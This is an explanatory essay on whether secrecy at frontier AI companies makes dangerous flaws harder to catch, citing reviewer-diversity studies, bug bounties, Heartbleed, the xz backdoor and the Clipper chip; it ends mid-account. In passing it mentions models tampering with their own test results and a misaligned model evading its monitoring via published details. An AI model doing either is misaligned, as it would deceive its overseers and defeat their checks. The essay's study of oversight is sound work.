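# Does secrecy in frontier AI development make dangerous flaws harder to catch?

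## What secrecy can do to the search for flaws

Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They keep much of the work secret, partly to protect what they sell and partly to keep dangerous abilities from people who would steal or misuse them. AI researchers used to put papers, code and datasets online routinely, but by 2023 that habit was weakening. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) noted that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had suggested the culture of open publishing might need to end, and that Anthropic rarely published research on capabilities for fear of speeding up the field.

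Secrecy may let flaws go unnoticed. A flaw is a property of a system that can cause serious harm and that its makers did not intend or do not know about. In a frontier model, it might be a trick that gets the model to help with a weapon, an unwanted goal that the model picked up in training, or a hole in the software that monitors it. A reviewer is any person, team or AI system that looks for flaws, inside or outside the organization. Red-teaming is review in which someone deliberately tries to make a system fail or misbehave. Secrecy shuts out many possible reviewers, but also attackers. The AI companies' record is too short to show which effect is larger, but software security, cryptography and secret state programs have dealt with the same trade-off for decades.

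### What companies hide, and from whom

A company can hide a model's existence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report on models the public has never used. No outside reviewer can check whether the employees' fears are justified. A company can instead announce a model but hide its weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. It can also hide how it trained the model, what its own tests found, and any incidents in which the model did damage or got past its limits.

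A company can keep some information about its AI secret and publish other information. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), wants companies to publish their best internal test scores and their arguments for why the public is safe, while keeping the model weights secret.

The effect of secrecy also depends on whether information is kept from the public, rivals, regulators or colleagues. Regulators get limited information about models that a company uses or tests internally but has not released. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. But neither that law nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what developers should disclose about internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*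 (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a blurred line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", which can leave systems in daily operational use outside the rules entirely.

Secrecy toward colleagues is called compartmentalization, which means that each person in an organization gets only the information needed for their own task. OpenAI's version, called "tenting", walls off code, data and even conversations between teams, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. One motive was to stop rivals from copying OpenAI's work, as it suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only cleared employees could discuss it in the shared parts of the office. "You either had everything or nothing," a person familiar with the policy told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's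 Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the system but still compartmentalizes information.

Secrecy can also deny reviewers access while doing little to stop the adversary it is aimed at. Kokotajlo expects China's government to learn of an American breakthrough by spying and hacking, whether or not the American public knows about it.

### Five steps to catching a flaw

To catch a flaw, a reviewer must have access to the system, examine it, recognize the flaw, report it, and be heard by someone who can act. Secrecy can prevent any of these steps.

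Most obviously, secrecy limits who can examine a system for flaws. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that three to nine months typically passed between a frontier capability first appearing inside a company and its announcement. He predicted that companies would stretch this period as models grew more powerful, leaving a few dozen people to establish whether the newest systems were trustworthy. Nobody has published a head count that would test this forecast. There is better evidence that access helps people find flaws. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of the evaluation group METR, who spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

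Even people with access to a model have to look for its flaws, and they look where they have a reason to. If one company's model learns to tamper with its own test results and the company says nothing, reviewers at other companies have no particular reason to check their models for the same problem. Information about how a company uses a model also helps reviewers decide where to look. Charnock and colleagues argue that if outsiders knew a model was writing training data for its successors, for example, they could identify that as a high-risk use.

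Recognizing a flaw often requires combining two pieces of information that compartmentalization keeps apart. For example, a tester might dismiss an odd behavior as noise, while a colleague on another team who knows about a training change that would explain it never hears of the behavior. Outside reviewers have a milder form of this problem when they don't know that an internal model is a variant of a public one. Knowing this would let them infer what safety training the model probably had and trace a behavior from one generation to the next.

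A reviewer who finds a flaw may not be free to publish it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. A reviewer bound by such terms can still tell the company, but other developers whose systems may have the same flaw may not learn of it, and outsiders may be less able to judge how well the company responds.

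Once a flaw is reported, someone still has to take the warning seriously. Kokotajlo worries that under secrecy one tiny group of executives and officials would read all the reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. Open organizations ignore warnings too. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes a known weakness of central risk teams, where warnings may end up "filed rather than acted on" because the people writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. But secrecy prevents an engineer who loses an internal argument from taking the evidence to outside experts, as they could in an open project, so whoever has the higher rank settles the dispute.

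Small chances of failure at each step add up. A reviewer with an 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps has only a 33% chance of getting through all of them.

### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy starts with attackers. A detailed account of a company's safeguards is useful to anyone who wants to get around them. Charnock and colleagues extend the worry to the models themselves: a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could use published details of its own monitoring to evade it. (Whether openness helps attackers as much as it helps defenders is an old dispute, and cryptographers have argued it longest.)

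Theft and copying are a separate concern. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the owner's safeguards, and published methods help every developer, including careless ones. Wasil and colleagues point out that even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI were highly safety-conscious, the remaining 10% might be the most likely to scale up and deploy a powerful model. They add that a company can publish later but can't undo publication, which favors waiting when the consequences are uncertain. The harm from a missed flaw is also irreversible, which weakens this last argument.

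Secrecy can also make insiders more candid. An engineer can write that a safeguard does not work if she expects the memo to stay inside the company. If she expects it to appear in a newspaper or a courtroom, she may soften the wording or write nothing. There is little direct evidence of this at AI companies. The closest support is an argument by Charnock and colleagues that a company that admits to running highly autonomous models with little human oversight invites scrutiny from the public and regulators, which gives it a motive to leave such admissions out of documents that outsiders will read. However, they also cite research from 2005 in which employees tended to improve their performance when they expected an audit.

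There are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Charnock and colleagues would give the public summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Kokotajlo once thought openness would feed a dangerous race, but he now thinks the race is happening anyway. He would go much further and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use.

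### How many reviewers, and how alike

Suppose each reviewer has a chance *p* of finding a given flaw, and the reviewers succeed or fail independently of one another. Each misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1, three reviewers find the flaw 27% of the time and ten find it 65% of the time. On this formula alone, a company that cuts its reviewers from ten to three loses more than half of its chance of finding the flaw.

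But real reviewers are rarely independent. In a hypothetical group, every member misses the same half of all flaws and finds each of the others with probability 0.2. Each member still finds 10% of flaws on average, so a test of individual skill can't distinguish this group from the reviewers above. Yet ten of them together find only 45% of flaws, and adding more can never raise that above 50%. The half they all miss is a shared blind spot, a kind of flaw that every reviewer in a group tends to miss for the same reason. Replacing five of the ten with people who have the opposite blind spot means that five reviewers can see each flaw, and the mixed team finds 67%.

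| Team (each member finds 10% of flaws on average) | 2 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 30 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 65% | 96% |
| All with the same blind spot | 18% | 45% | just under 50% |
| Half with one blind spot, half with the opposite one | 20% | 67% | 96% |

The difference is barely noticeable with two reviewers but grows with the size of the team, so an organization that judges its review process by small trials could easily miss the problem.

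The general result comes from work on backup software. Engineers had hoped that if separate teams wrote separate programs for the same job, the programs would fail independently, so that two programs that each failed once in a thousand times would fail together once in a million. In a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs went through a million test cases and failed together far more often than that. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, built a mathematical model of such joint failures. Put in terms of reviewers A and B who do not influence each other, their result is

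chance that both miss a flaw = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance of the two miss rates across flaws

The covariance is positive when A tends to struggle with the same flaws as B, and negative when A struggles where B does well. In the example above, it is 0.01 for two reviewers with the same blind spot, so 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.01, or 82%, of flaws get past both. For two with opposite blind spots, it is −0.01, and 80% get past both. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that teams that never speak to each other still make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a task are hard for nearly everyone.

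In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved the corresponding result for people looking for faults in a single program. They illustrated it with an experiment on simulated railway signalling software. The experimenters put eight known faults into each of two programs, then trained some students to find faults by reading the code and others to find them by running tests. In the second program, 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed one particular fault. For another fault, 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed it.

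Littlewood and colleagues used these miss rates to calculate what share of faults would survive two rounds of review. In the second program, two rounds of reading would leave 25.3% of the faults unfound, two rounds of testing 32.9%, and one round of each only 17.9%. If the two methods had missed faults independently, one round of each would have left 21.7%, so here each method tended to do better on the faults the other missed. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, but one round of each would still leave fewer faults than two rounds of reading, 19.9% against 23.5%. The data cover only sixteen faults and a few dozen students, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight.

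Secrecy reduces the number of reviewers and probably makes the remaining ones more alike, since they passed the same hiring process, use the same tools and hold the same beliefs about what could go wrong. The last two of the five steps can also fail for all reviewers at once. If there is a 30% chance that management will dismiss every warning of a certain kind, adding reviewers cannot raise the chance of a repair above 70%.

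A secretive company can use AI systems to add reviewers without letting outsiders in. These systems are cheap and can work in large numbers, but they share blind spots too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, with extra overlap between models from the same developer. A secretive company's own models are the ones it can most easily use as reviewers.

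Tests on program code have mostly given similar results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) used majority voting to combine programs written by twelve models, and found that reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied Littlewood and Miller's framework to AI-written programs and got more encouraging results. Pairing programs from different sources helped, though how much depended on the task and the programming language.

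Mixing models seems to help a little or not at all when AI systems look for faults in existing code. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten small models could rediscover 95 real security flaws. Four passes by the best model found 65, while one pass each by four different models found an expected 68. All ten models missed the same 11. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewing code changes largely caught the same bugs, and in 19 of 150 samples none of them found anything. Stronger models would no doubt find more, but going by Goel and colleagues, they might also miss more of the same flaws as each other.

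### Three traps in comparing secret and open projects

The total number of flaws in secret and open projects can't be compared, because nobody can count the flaws that haven't been found. A closed system with no known flaws may be sound, or it may have had no competent reviewers. Open systems have the same problem. The flaws that Simecek and colleagues used came from open-source projects, where years of human review and automated testing had missed them before an AI system found them. Experiments with planted flaws avoid this problem because the experimenters know the total, but the total is rarely known outside a laboratory.

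Open projects also reveal more of their failures. A company that publishes every incident will look more accident-prone than a rival that publishes none, even if it is safer. The public mostly hears about events in secret programs that were too big to hide or that emerged from an archive decades later. Small errors leave little trace, whether insiders fixed them or never caught them. The secret programs that people remember are therefore a skewed sample, with too many disasters and famous triumphs.

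The last problem with comparing secret and open projects is that they also differ in money and talent. A government in wartime can assign the country's best scientists to a project and pay for every check they ask for, while a widely used piece of open-source software may depend on a few volunteers. If the secret project makes fewer mistakes, secrecy need not be the reason. Officials also sometimes classify a program that is already in trouble, which can make secrecy look more harmful than it is. The comparison is fairer when the same system was first closed and later open, or when records allow someone to trace a single flaw and see who knew about it and at which step the search failed.

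## Code review, bug bounties and flaws in open source software

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open source software. Much of the internet runs on it, and its supporters have long argued that openness makes it safer. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. If the law holds, a company that keeps outsiders from inspecting its software gives up its best means of finding flaws.

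In his longer, more careful wording, Raymond predicts that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds added that these are often different people and that finding the problem "is the bigger challenge". Neither statement requires anyone to read code, since users can run into bugs without seeing it. In the 2000s, an essay on Microsoft's security blog used this point to argue that, by Raymond's own reasoning, a closed product could have plenty of eyeballs, since more than a million people tried out a major update to Windows XP before its release. The essay also pointed out that people don't necessarily inspect code just because they're allowed to.

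Microsoft was competing with Linux and had a motive to make both points, but they are fair. An AI company that releases a model but keeps its weights secret still hears from users when something goes wrong, whereas it gets no outside reports about a model that only its own staff use.

### One, two or four reviewers

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes an experiment at the telephone equipment maker Lucent, where programmers were writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in 1994 and 1995. Whenever someone finished a piece of code, typically about 300 lines, the experimenters drew one, two or four reviewers at random from a pool of eleven experienced developers. The reviewers read the code alone, then met to agree on a list of defects. A different team reviewed some pieces a second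 time. The experiment covered 88 inspections over 18 months.

Single reviewers did worse than pairs, but teams of four found no more defects than teams of two. Adding a second pair didn't help either.

The reviewers were not duplicating each other's work, which weakens this result as evidence against Linus's law. In the typical team, no two people found the same defect before the meeting, and members of the larger teams each found about as many defects as members of pairs. Teams of four should therefore have found roughly twice as many defects as pairs. Either chance hid the difference (only 13 inspections used a team of four), or the extra defects were lost before the final list. Porter and colleagues suspected that they were lost in the meetings. Teams of four dismissed a larger share of the issues that members raised, and some of those may have been real defects. If so, the larger teams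 saw the flaws but failed to get them accepted, which is the last of the five steps to catching a flaw.

Security flaws are harder to spot than ordinary bugs because the program works normally until somebody attacks it. Matthew Finifter's dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, describes a study in which he and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, although they were of three familiar types. Reviewers' results varied a great deal, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

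A company that relies on a few reviewers therefore depends on having picked the right people, and it can't judge that from their résumés. It also can't screen out bad reviewers by counting false alarms, since that would penalize some of the best.

Many reviewers don't have security in mind. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 developers, more than half of whom worked on security-sensitive software, what they look for when they review code. Nine mentioned security, but 111 said they always consider it once the survey brought up the subject. In a separate experiment, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it after someone told them it was there, although 60 still couldn't. A warning can therefore help as much as an extra reviewer and costs almost nothing, provided that the people who know about the problem are free to pass it on.

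### Mistakes that many people make

Shared blind spots also limit what extra reviewers can add. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) helps show where these blind spots come from. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They did not discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran it on a million more.

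Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

The students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Drawing students from two universities didn't help, because in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the common mistakes.

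About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that the share may be so high because ordinary testing removes one-off slips and leaves behind the errors that people typically make. If an organization reviews its work thoroughly but always with the same sort of people, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones that the next such reviewer would also miss.

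In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Each of 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 results passed the entry test. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compared the two experiments and calculated how many joint failures chance alone would produce. The table combines its figures with those of Ron and colleagues.

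| Programs | Number | Joint failures expected by chance | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI systems, 2026 | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| AI systems, Pascal only | 13 | 6 | 426 |
| AI systems, Python only | 18 | 57 | 424 |
| AI systems, Rust only | 17 | 6 | 424 |

Each language on its own accounts for nearly all of the 429 joint failures, so programs in all three must have failed on the same few hundred inputs, and using different languages added almost no diversity.

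Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote on each answer, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement, and about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once in a million tests, a roughly thousandfold improvement.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had ruled out ambiguity as the cause in their own experiment and blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and rounding. A more varied team might fill gaps in knowledge, but reviewers who all work from the same flawed specification are liable to repeat its errors, however varied they are.

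### What newcomers find

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Bounties attract people a company would never have thought to hire, and they leave a public record of who found what. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 35 bounty programs on HackerOne, a website that runs them for many organizations.

"Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?" found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one bug bounty program. In its model, someone who has found a bug has a fixed chance, below 100%, of finding another. If that chance is 80%, the researcher will find four more on average. Discoveries across a whole program also peaked soon after launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so the rate after ten weeks was about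 40% of the rate after one. Later bugs paid better on average, but not by enough to keep researchers from moving on to newer programs.

The number of bugs found in a bug bounty program grew faster than the number of researchers who joined it. Taken at face value, this means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the number of bugs found, which is a stronger result than Raymond's slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," implies. This probably overstates the effect of adding researchers, since programs with easy bugs or generous rewards attract more of them in the first place.

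The limit on what each person finds is better evidence for openness. It fits an older theory that each researcher's skills and habits expose some bugs and miss others. A permanent staff might also stop finding new bugs, although salaried employees can't switch to a better-paying target as bounty hunters do, and Maillart and colleagues couldn't fully separate running out of ideas from losing interest. According to Finifter's dissertation, the bounty programs for the Chrome and Firefox browsers also compared well on cost with hiring full-time security researchers.

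Bounty data leave out everyone who reports flaws without pay. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (2021), Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues gathered a wider sample from four large open source projects: the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), Mozilla programs such as Firefox, the Apache web server and the programming language PHP. They identified 2,193 people and organizations that had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities.

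About 20% of the reporters made 80% of the reports, though the split varied by project. At Mozilla, 22% of reporters made 78% of the reports, while at Apache 41% made 59%. The most productive reporters were often specialists. Of the 18 who had each reported more than 20 flaws in the Linux kernel, 13 concentrated on a single category, such as memory errors or faulty permissions. Only 83 people reported flaws in more than one of the four projects.

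A small group of experts reports most of the flaws, but its members keep changing. In a typical year, about half of the people who reported flaws in Linux or Mozilla had never done so before. Outside Mozilla, even the ten most productive reporters on each project usually stayed active for only two to five years. A closed team made up of the best reviewers at the start would have missed most of the people who later became the best.

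Most finders were also outsiders. Mozilla's own people found about a third of its vulnerabilities, and the organizations behind the other three projects found less than a tenth of theirs. These figures exaggerate the loss that secrecy would cause, because a closed project would hire more security staff and because the Linux kernel depends on developers from many different companies. Still, several of the most productive outsiders worked for large technology companies. Google and the Chinese company Tencent sent Mozilla the most outside reports, although Google makes a rival browser. A closed project loses well-funded professional reviewers like these, who have no stake in the product's reputation.

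### Writing code is not reviewing it

One of the best-known results about Linus's law seems to contradict it. In *Secure open source collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) studied a version of the Linux kernel sold by Red Hat. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than other files. Files changed by separate groups that did not collaborate were also more likely to be vulnerable.

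Several things could explain why files with many contributors have more known vulnerabilities. Every change can introduce an error, and someone who edits a file only once may not know what the rest of the code assumes about it. In that case, having many contributors would itself make the code less secure. But files that many people edit are also often large, complicated and important, which would make them error-prone no matter who edited them. People also tend to look for flaws in important files, so those files would have more known vulnerabilities even if they had no more in total.

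None of this is strong evidence about reviewers, because the study counted the people who changed the code, and most of the people who find flaws are not among them. In the data that Alexopoulos and colleagues collected, only 35% of the people who reported a vulnerability had ever contributed code to any of the four projects. A company could have hundreds of engineers working on a model but very few people looking for its flaws. It could also let thousands of outsiders examine the model without letting any of them change it.

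In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) later looked at actual reviewers. They combined records of 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, the open source project behind Chrome, with 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review fixes for vulnerabilities.

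The first finding doesn't mean that reviewers do harm. A programmer who is nervous about a change will ask more people to check it, so risky code gets more reviewers. Early evidence from Chromium that reviews with more than two reviewers catch more security problems is compatible with this finding. The way code is assigned to reviewers doesn't easily explain the second finding. Projects presumably send their most delicate code to people with security experience, which should make those files look worse, but they looked better.

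Studies like these can't settle how much openness helps, because only Porter and colleagues assigned reviewers at random, and their study covered just eleven people in one company. No one has run an experiment that kept half of a large body of code closed and compared it with the open half.

### How long flaws lasted in code that anyone could read

Individual flaws in open source code show how slow public review can be. The most famous is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a mistake in the heartbeat, a minor feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender states how long the message is, and OpenSSL didn't check whether that was true. An attacker could send a single character, claim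 that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or encryption keys.

The flawed OpenSSL code was public and had passed a review, but about two years went by before anyone reported the flaw. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon then found it independently, within about two weeks of each other. If people had been reading the code at a steady rate, so that each discovery was equally likely to fall on any day in those two years, the chance of the two landing so close together would have been about 4%. A more natural explanation is that people had begun to look more closely. Apple had just fixed an embarrassing hole in its own encryption software, and people had started to wonder what else they had overlooked. Jim Zemlin, then the head of the Linux Foundation,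 said that in cases like this "the eyeballs weren't really looking". OpenSSL had only one full-time developer at the time.

OpenBSD is a fairer test of what review can do, because its developers are known for auditing their own code. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tracked vulnerabilities in this operating system over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already in the code at the start. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, which suggests that developers and users were gradually reducing the number left. But progress was slow, with the median old flaw surviving for at least 2.6 years after the study period began.

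The figures for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, are worse. *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* (2015), by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, covers all 30 of the tool's known security flaws. On average, a flaw had been in the code for 2,100 days, more than five and a half years, by the time someone fixed it. Stenberg thought every one was fairly obvious once somebody had pointed it out. Most people found the flaws by running into a problem while using curl and looking for the cause, not by reading the code.

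On average, the project published the details of a flaw 19 days after someone reported it. Mistakes had gone undiscovered for about a hundred times as long, which fits Torvalds's remark about finding bugs. Half of the reports had come in the previous two years, although most of the code was much older. The code had been open the whole time, so openness alone can't explain the increase in reports, and more people had probably started looking.

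(All of these averages leave out the flaws that nobody had found yet, some of which must have been older still.)

The flaw in xz, a data-compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux, was deliberate. For years Lasse Collin maintained xz alone and unpaid. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send in useful improvements. Other accounts, which may well have belonged to the same operation, complained about the project's slow pace, and Collin eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way for its owner to take over certain computers that accept remote logins.

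Five weeks later, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, announced the discovery. Freund had been investigating why logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should, not reviewing xz, and traced the delay through several layers of other people's software to the backdoor. The compromised version had not yet reached the stable releases of the main Linux distributions.

Both sides have cited the xz backdoor as evidence. Openness let a stranger, Jia Tan, contribute harmful code, and nobody spotted it by reading the code. Jia Tan hid it in files that looked like test data and put the script that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where reviewers would normally look. On the other hand, Freund could trace the problem only because the software was open. With a closed product, Freund could only have reported the slow login to the vendor.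 Closed companies are also vulnerable to this kind of attack, since a spy can apply for a job there.

### Old flaws that AI systems found

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The flaw was present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and it went undetected through another two decades of audits. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic restricted access to the model because attackers could use the same skill.

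Anthropic has since run a large search of open source software using this and other Claude models. It follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker about a flaw and giving them time to fix it before telling the public. By November 2, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, according to the running count in Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 candidates, most of them not checked by outside firms, to 680 projects, which had fixed 629.

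The projects had therefore fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Some of the reports were recent, and fixes take time. But Anthropic says that human checking is what limits how many flaws it can report, and that many confirmed flaws are still waiting. In curl's early history, flaws sat unnoticed for years and then became public within weeks of a report. Now a model can find them faster than people can deal with them. Finding bugs may have been the bigger challenge for 25 years, as Torvalds said, but that no longer seems true for open source code.

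The backlog is also a reason for some secrecy. Anyone with a similar model could exploit the unfixed flaws, so Anthropic withholds the details for now. To stay accountable, it publishes a kind of digital fingerprint of each finding, which reveals none of the details but will let outsiders check them against it later.

Much of the evidence about these discoveries fits Linus's law, with flaws being found once the code finally got enough scrutiny. Of the roughly 95 entries with public identifiers that Anthropic had listed by November, about 70% are memory errors, in which a program reads, writes or reuses memory that it shouldn't. Heartbleed was a memory error too, and security engineers have looked for them for decades. Many of the new ones are in unglamorous code, such as the code that lets LibreOffice open old file formats. A skilled person could probably have found most of these flaws with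 enough time, but few skilled people want to spend a month reading that code.

However, some of the flaws suggest that the models are a different kind of reviewer. For years, projects have used automated tools called fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers can easily miss flaws that make a program give the wrong answer without crashing. In wolfSSL, an encryption library, Claude found that a forger could get a false signature accepted by setting both of its numbers to zero, which doesn't cause a crash. A human expert would know to check for this, and a fuzzer could test millions of inputs, but a model can do some of both. By Littlewood and Miller's formula, that makes it a valuable addition to a team of humans and fuzzers.

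Separating the two explanations would require paying human experts to put comparable effort into the same files, and nobody has published such a comparison. Judging by the kinds of flaws found, most of the gain seems to come from having far more competent attention available, and a smaller but important part from a new way of looking. That second part may shrink over time. The small models that Simecek and colleagues tested already shared a blind spot. If every project comes to rely on similar models, the flaws that survive will be the ones those models miss, just as the mistakes that survived testing in 1986 were often ones several students had made.

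AI reviewers also change the drawbacks of secrecy. Anthropic could search those 680 projects because their code was public. The owner of closed software can also run a capable model over its own code, so it no longer needs outsiders just to get enough of the code reviewed. But it still has to decide to look and to act on what it finds, and nobody outside can tell whether it has.

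## Secret and published ciphers

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Sooner or later the enemy will capture a cipher machine and learn its design. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but it can't quickly replace a design built into thousands of machines.

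Kerckhoffs's principle allows a cipher's design to be kept secret, as long as the cipher would remain secure if the design were exposed. The usual argument for publishing is that nobody can be confident a cipher is that strong until many capable people have tried and failed to break it. Governments have sometimes replied that they already employ enough capable people. A few of their secret ciphers later became public, so outsiders could check them.

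### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), American officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly drew up an alternative, the Clipper chip, and AT&T agreed to use it. The government announced the chip in April 1993.

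The Clipper chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher that the NSA designed. It also let the government listen in through a system called key escrow. Every chip had its own permanent key, and two agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of that call's key, locked with the permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, collect the two halves from the agencies and unlock the call.

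The government kept Skipjack secret mainly to protect the wiretaps. Anyone with the design could have built a device that worked with Clipper phones but left out the escrow data. Publishing the design would also have revealed techniques that the NSA used to protect classified messages.

To reassure a skeptical public, the government's standards agency, NIST, invited eleven outside experts to examine the cipher. Six declined. The other five met for three days in June 1993, worked separately for a few weeks and met for another three days in July. Skipjack's designer explained the whole cipher to them, including the reason for each feature. They reported that July in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993).

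That was far too little time to repeat the NSA's evaluation, so the reviewers mainly examined how the agency had carried it out. They also ran some tests of their own, such as checking whether the scrambled output looked random, and found no weakness. To estimate how long Skipjack would resist an attacker who tried every possible key, they compared it with DES, the standard cipher of the time. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long and DES's were 56, so Skipjack had 2^24 (about 17 million) times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for an attack on Skipjack to become as cheap as an attack on DES was in 1993.

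Brickell and colleagues concluded that the cipher was strong and would stay strong if its design became known, so it satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle. They judged only the cipher, though, and warned that the security of calls depended on the whole system. NSA staff had briefed them on the escrow data, but parts of the escrow system were unfinished, so they left it for a later report. Someone who heard only that independent experts had approved Clipper's encryption could easily have thought they had approved the whole system.

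Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the part that the five experts had put off examining. After NSA staff visited the lab, Blaze and a colleague posted a neutral summary of the briefing online, with the agency's permission. The NSA then invited Blaze to its headquarters, handed over a sample card with a newer version of the chip, and agreed to let Blaze publish the results of any experiments.

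Blaze did not know how Skipjack worked or exactly how the chip put the escrow data together. He could only send inputs to the card and read its outputs, but this black-box access was enough to study how the chip enforced escrow. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the escrow data passed a built-in 16-bit check. Such a check has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep trying until meaningless data happened to pass. The call would then have Skipjack's full protection, and the government would be unable to listen.

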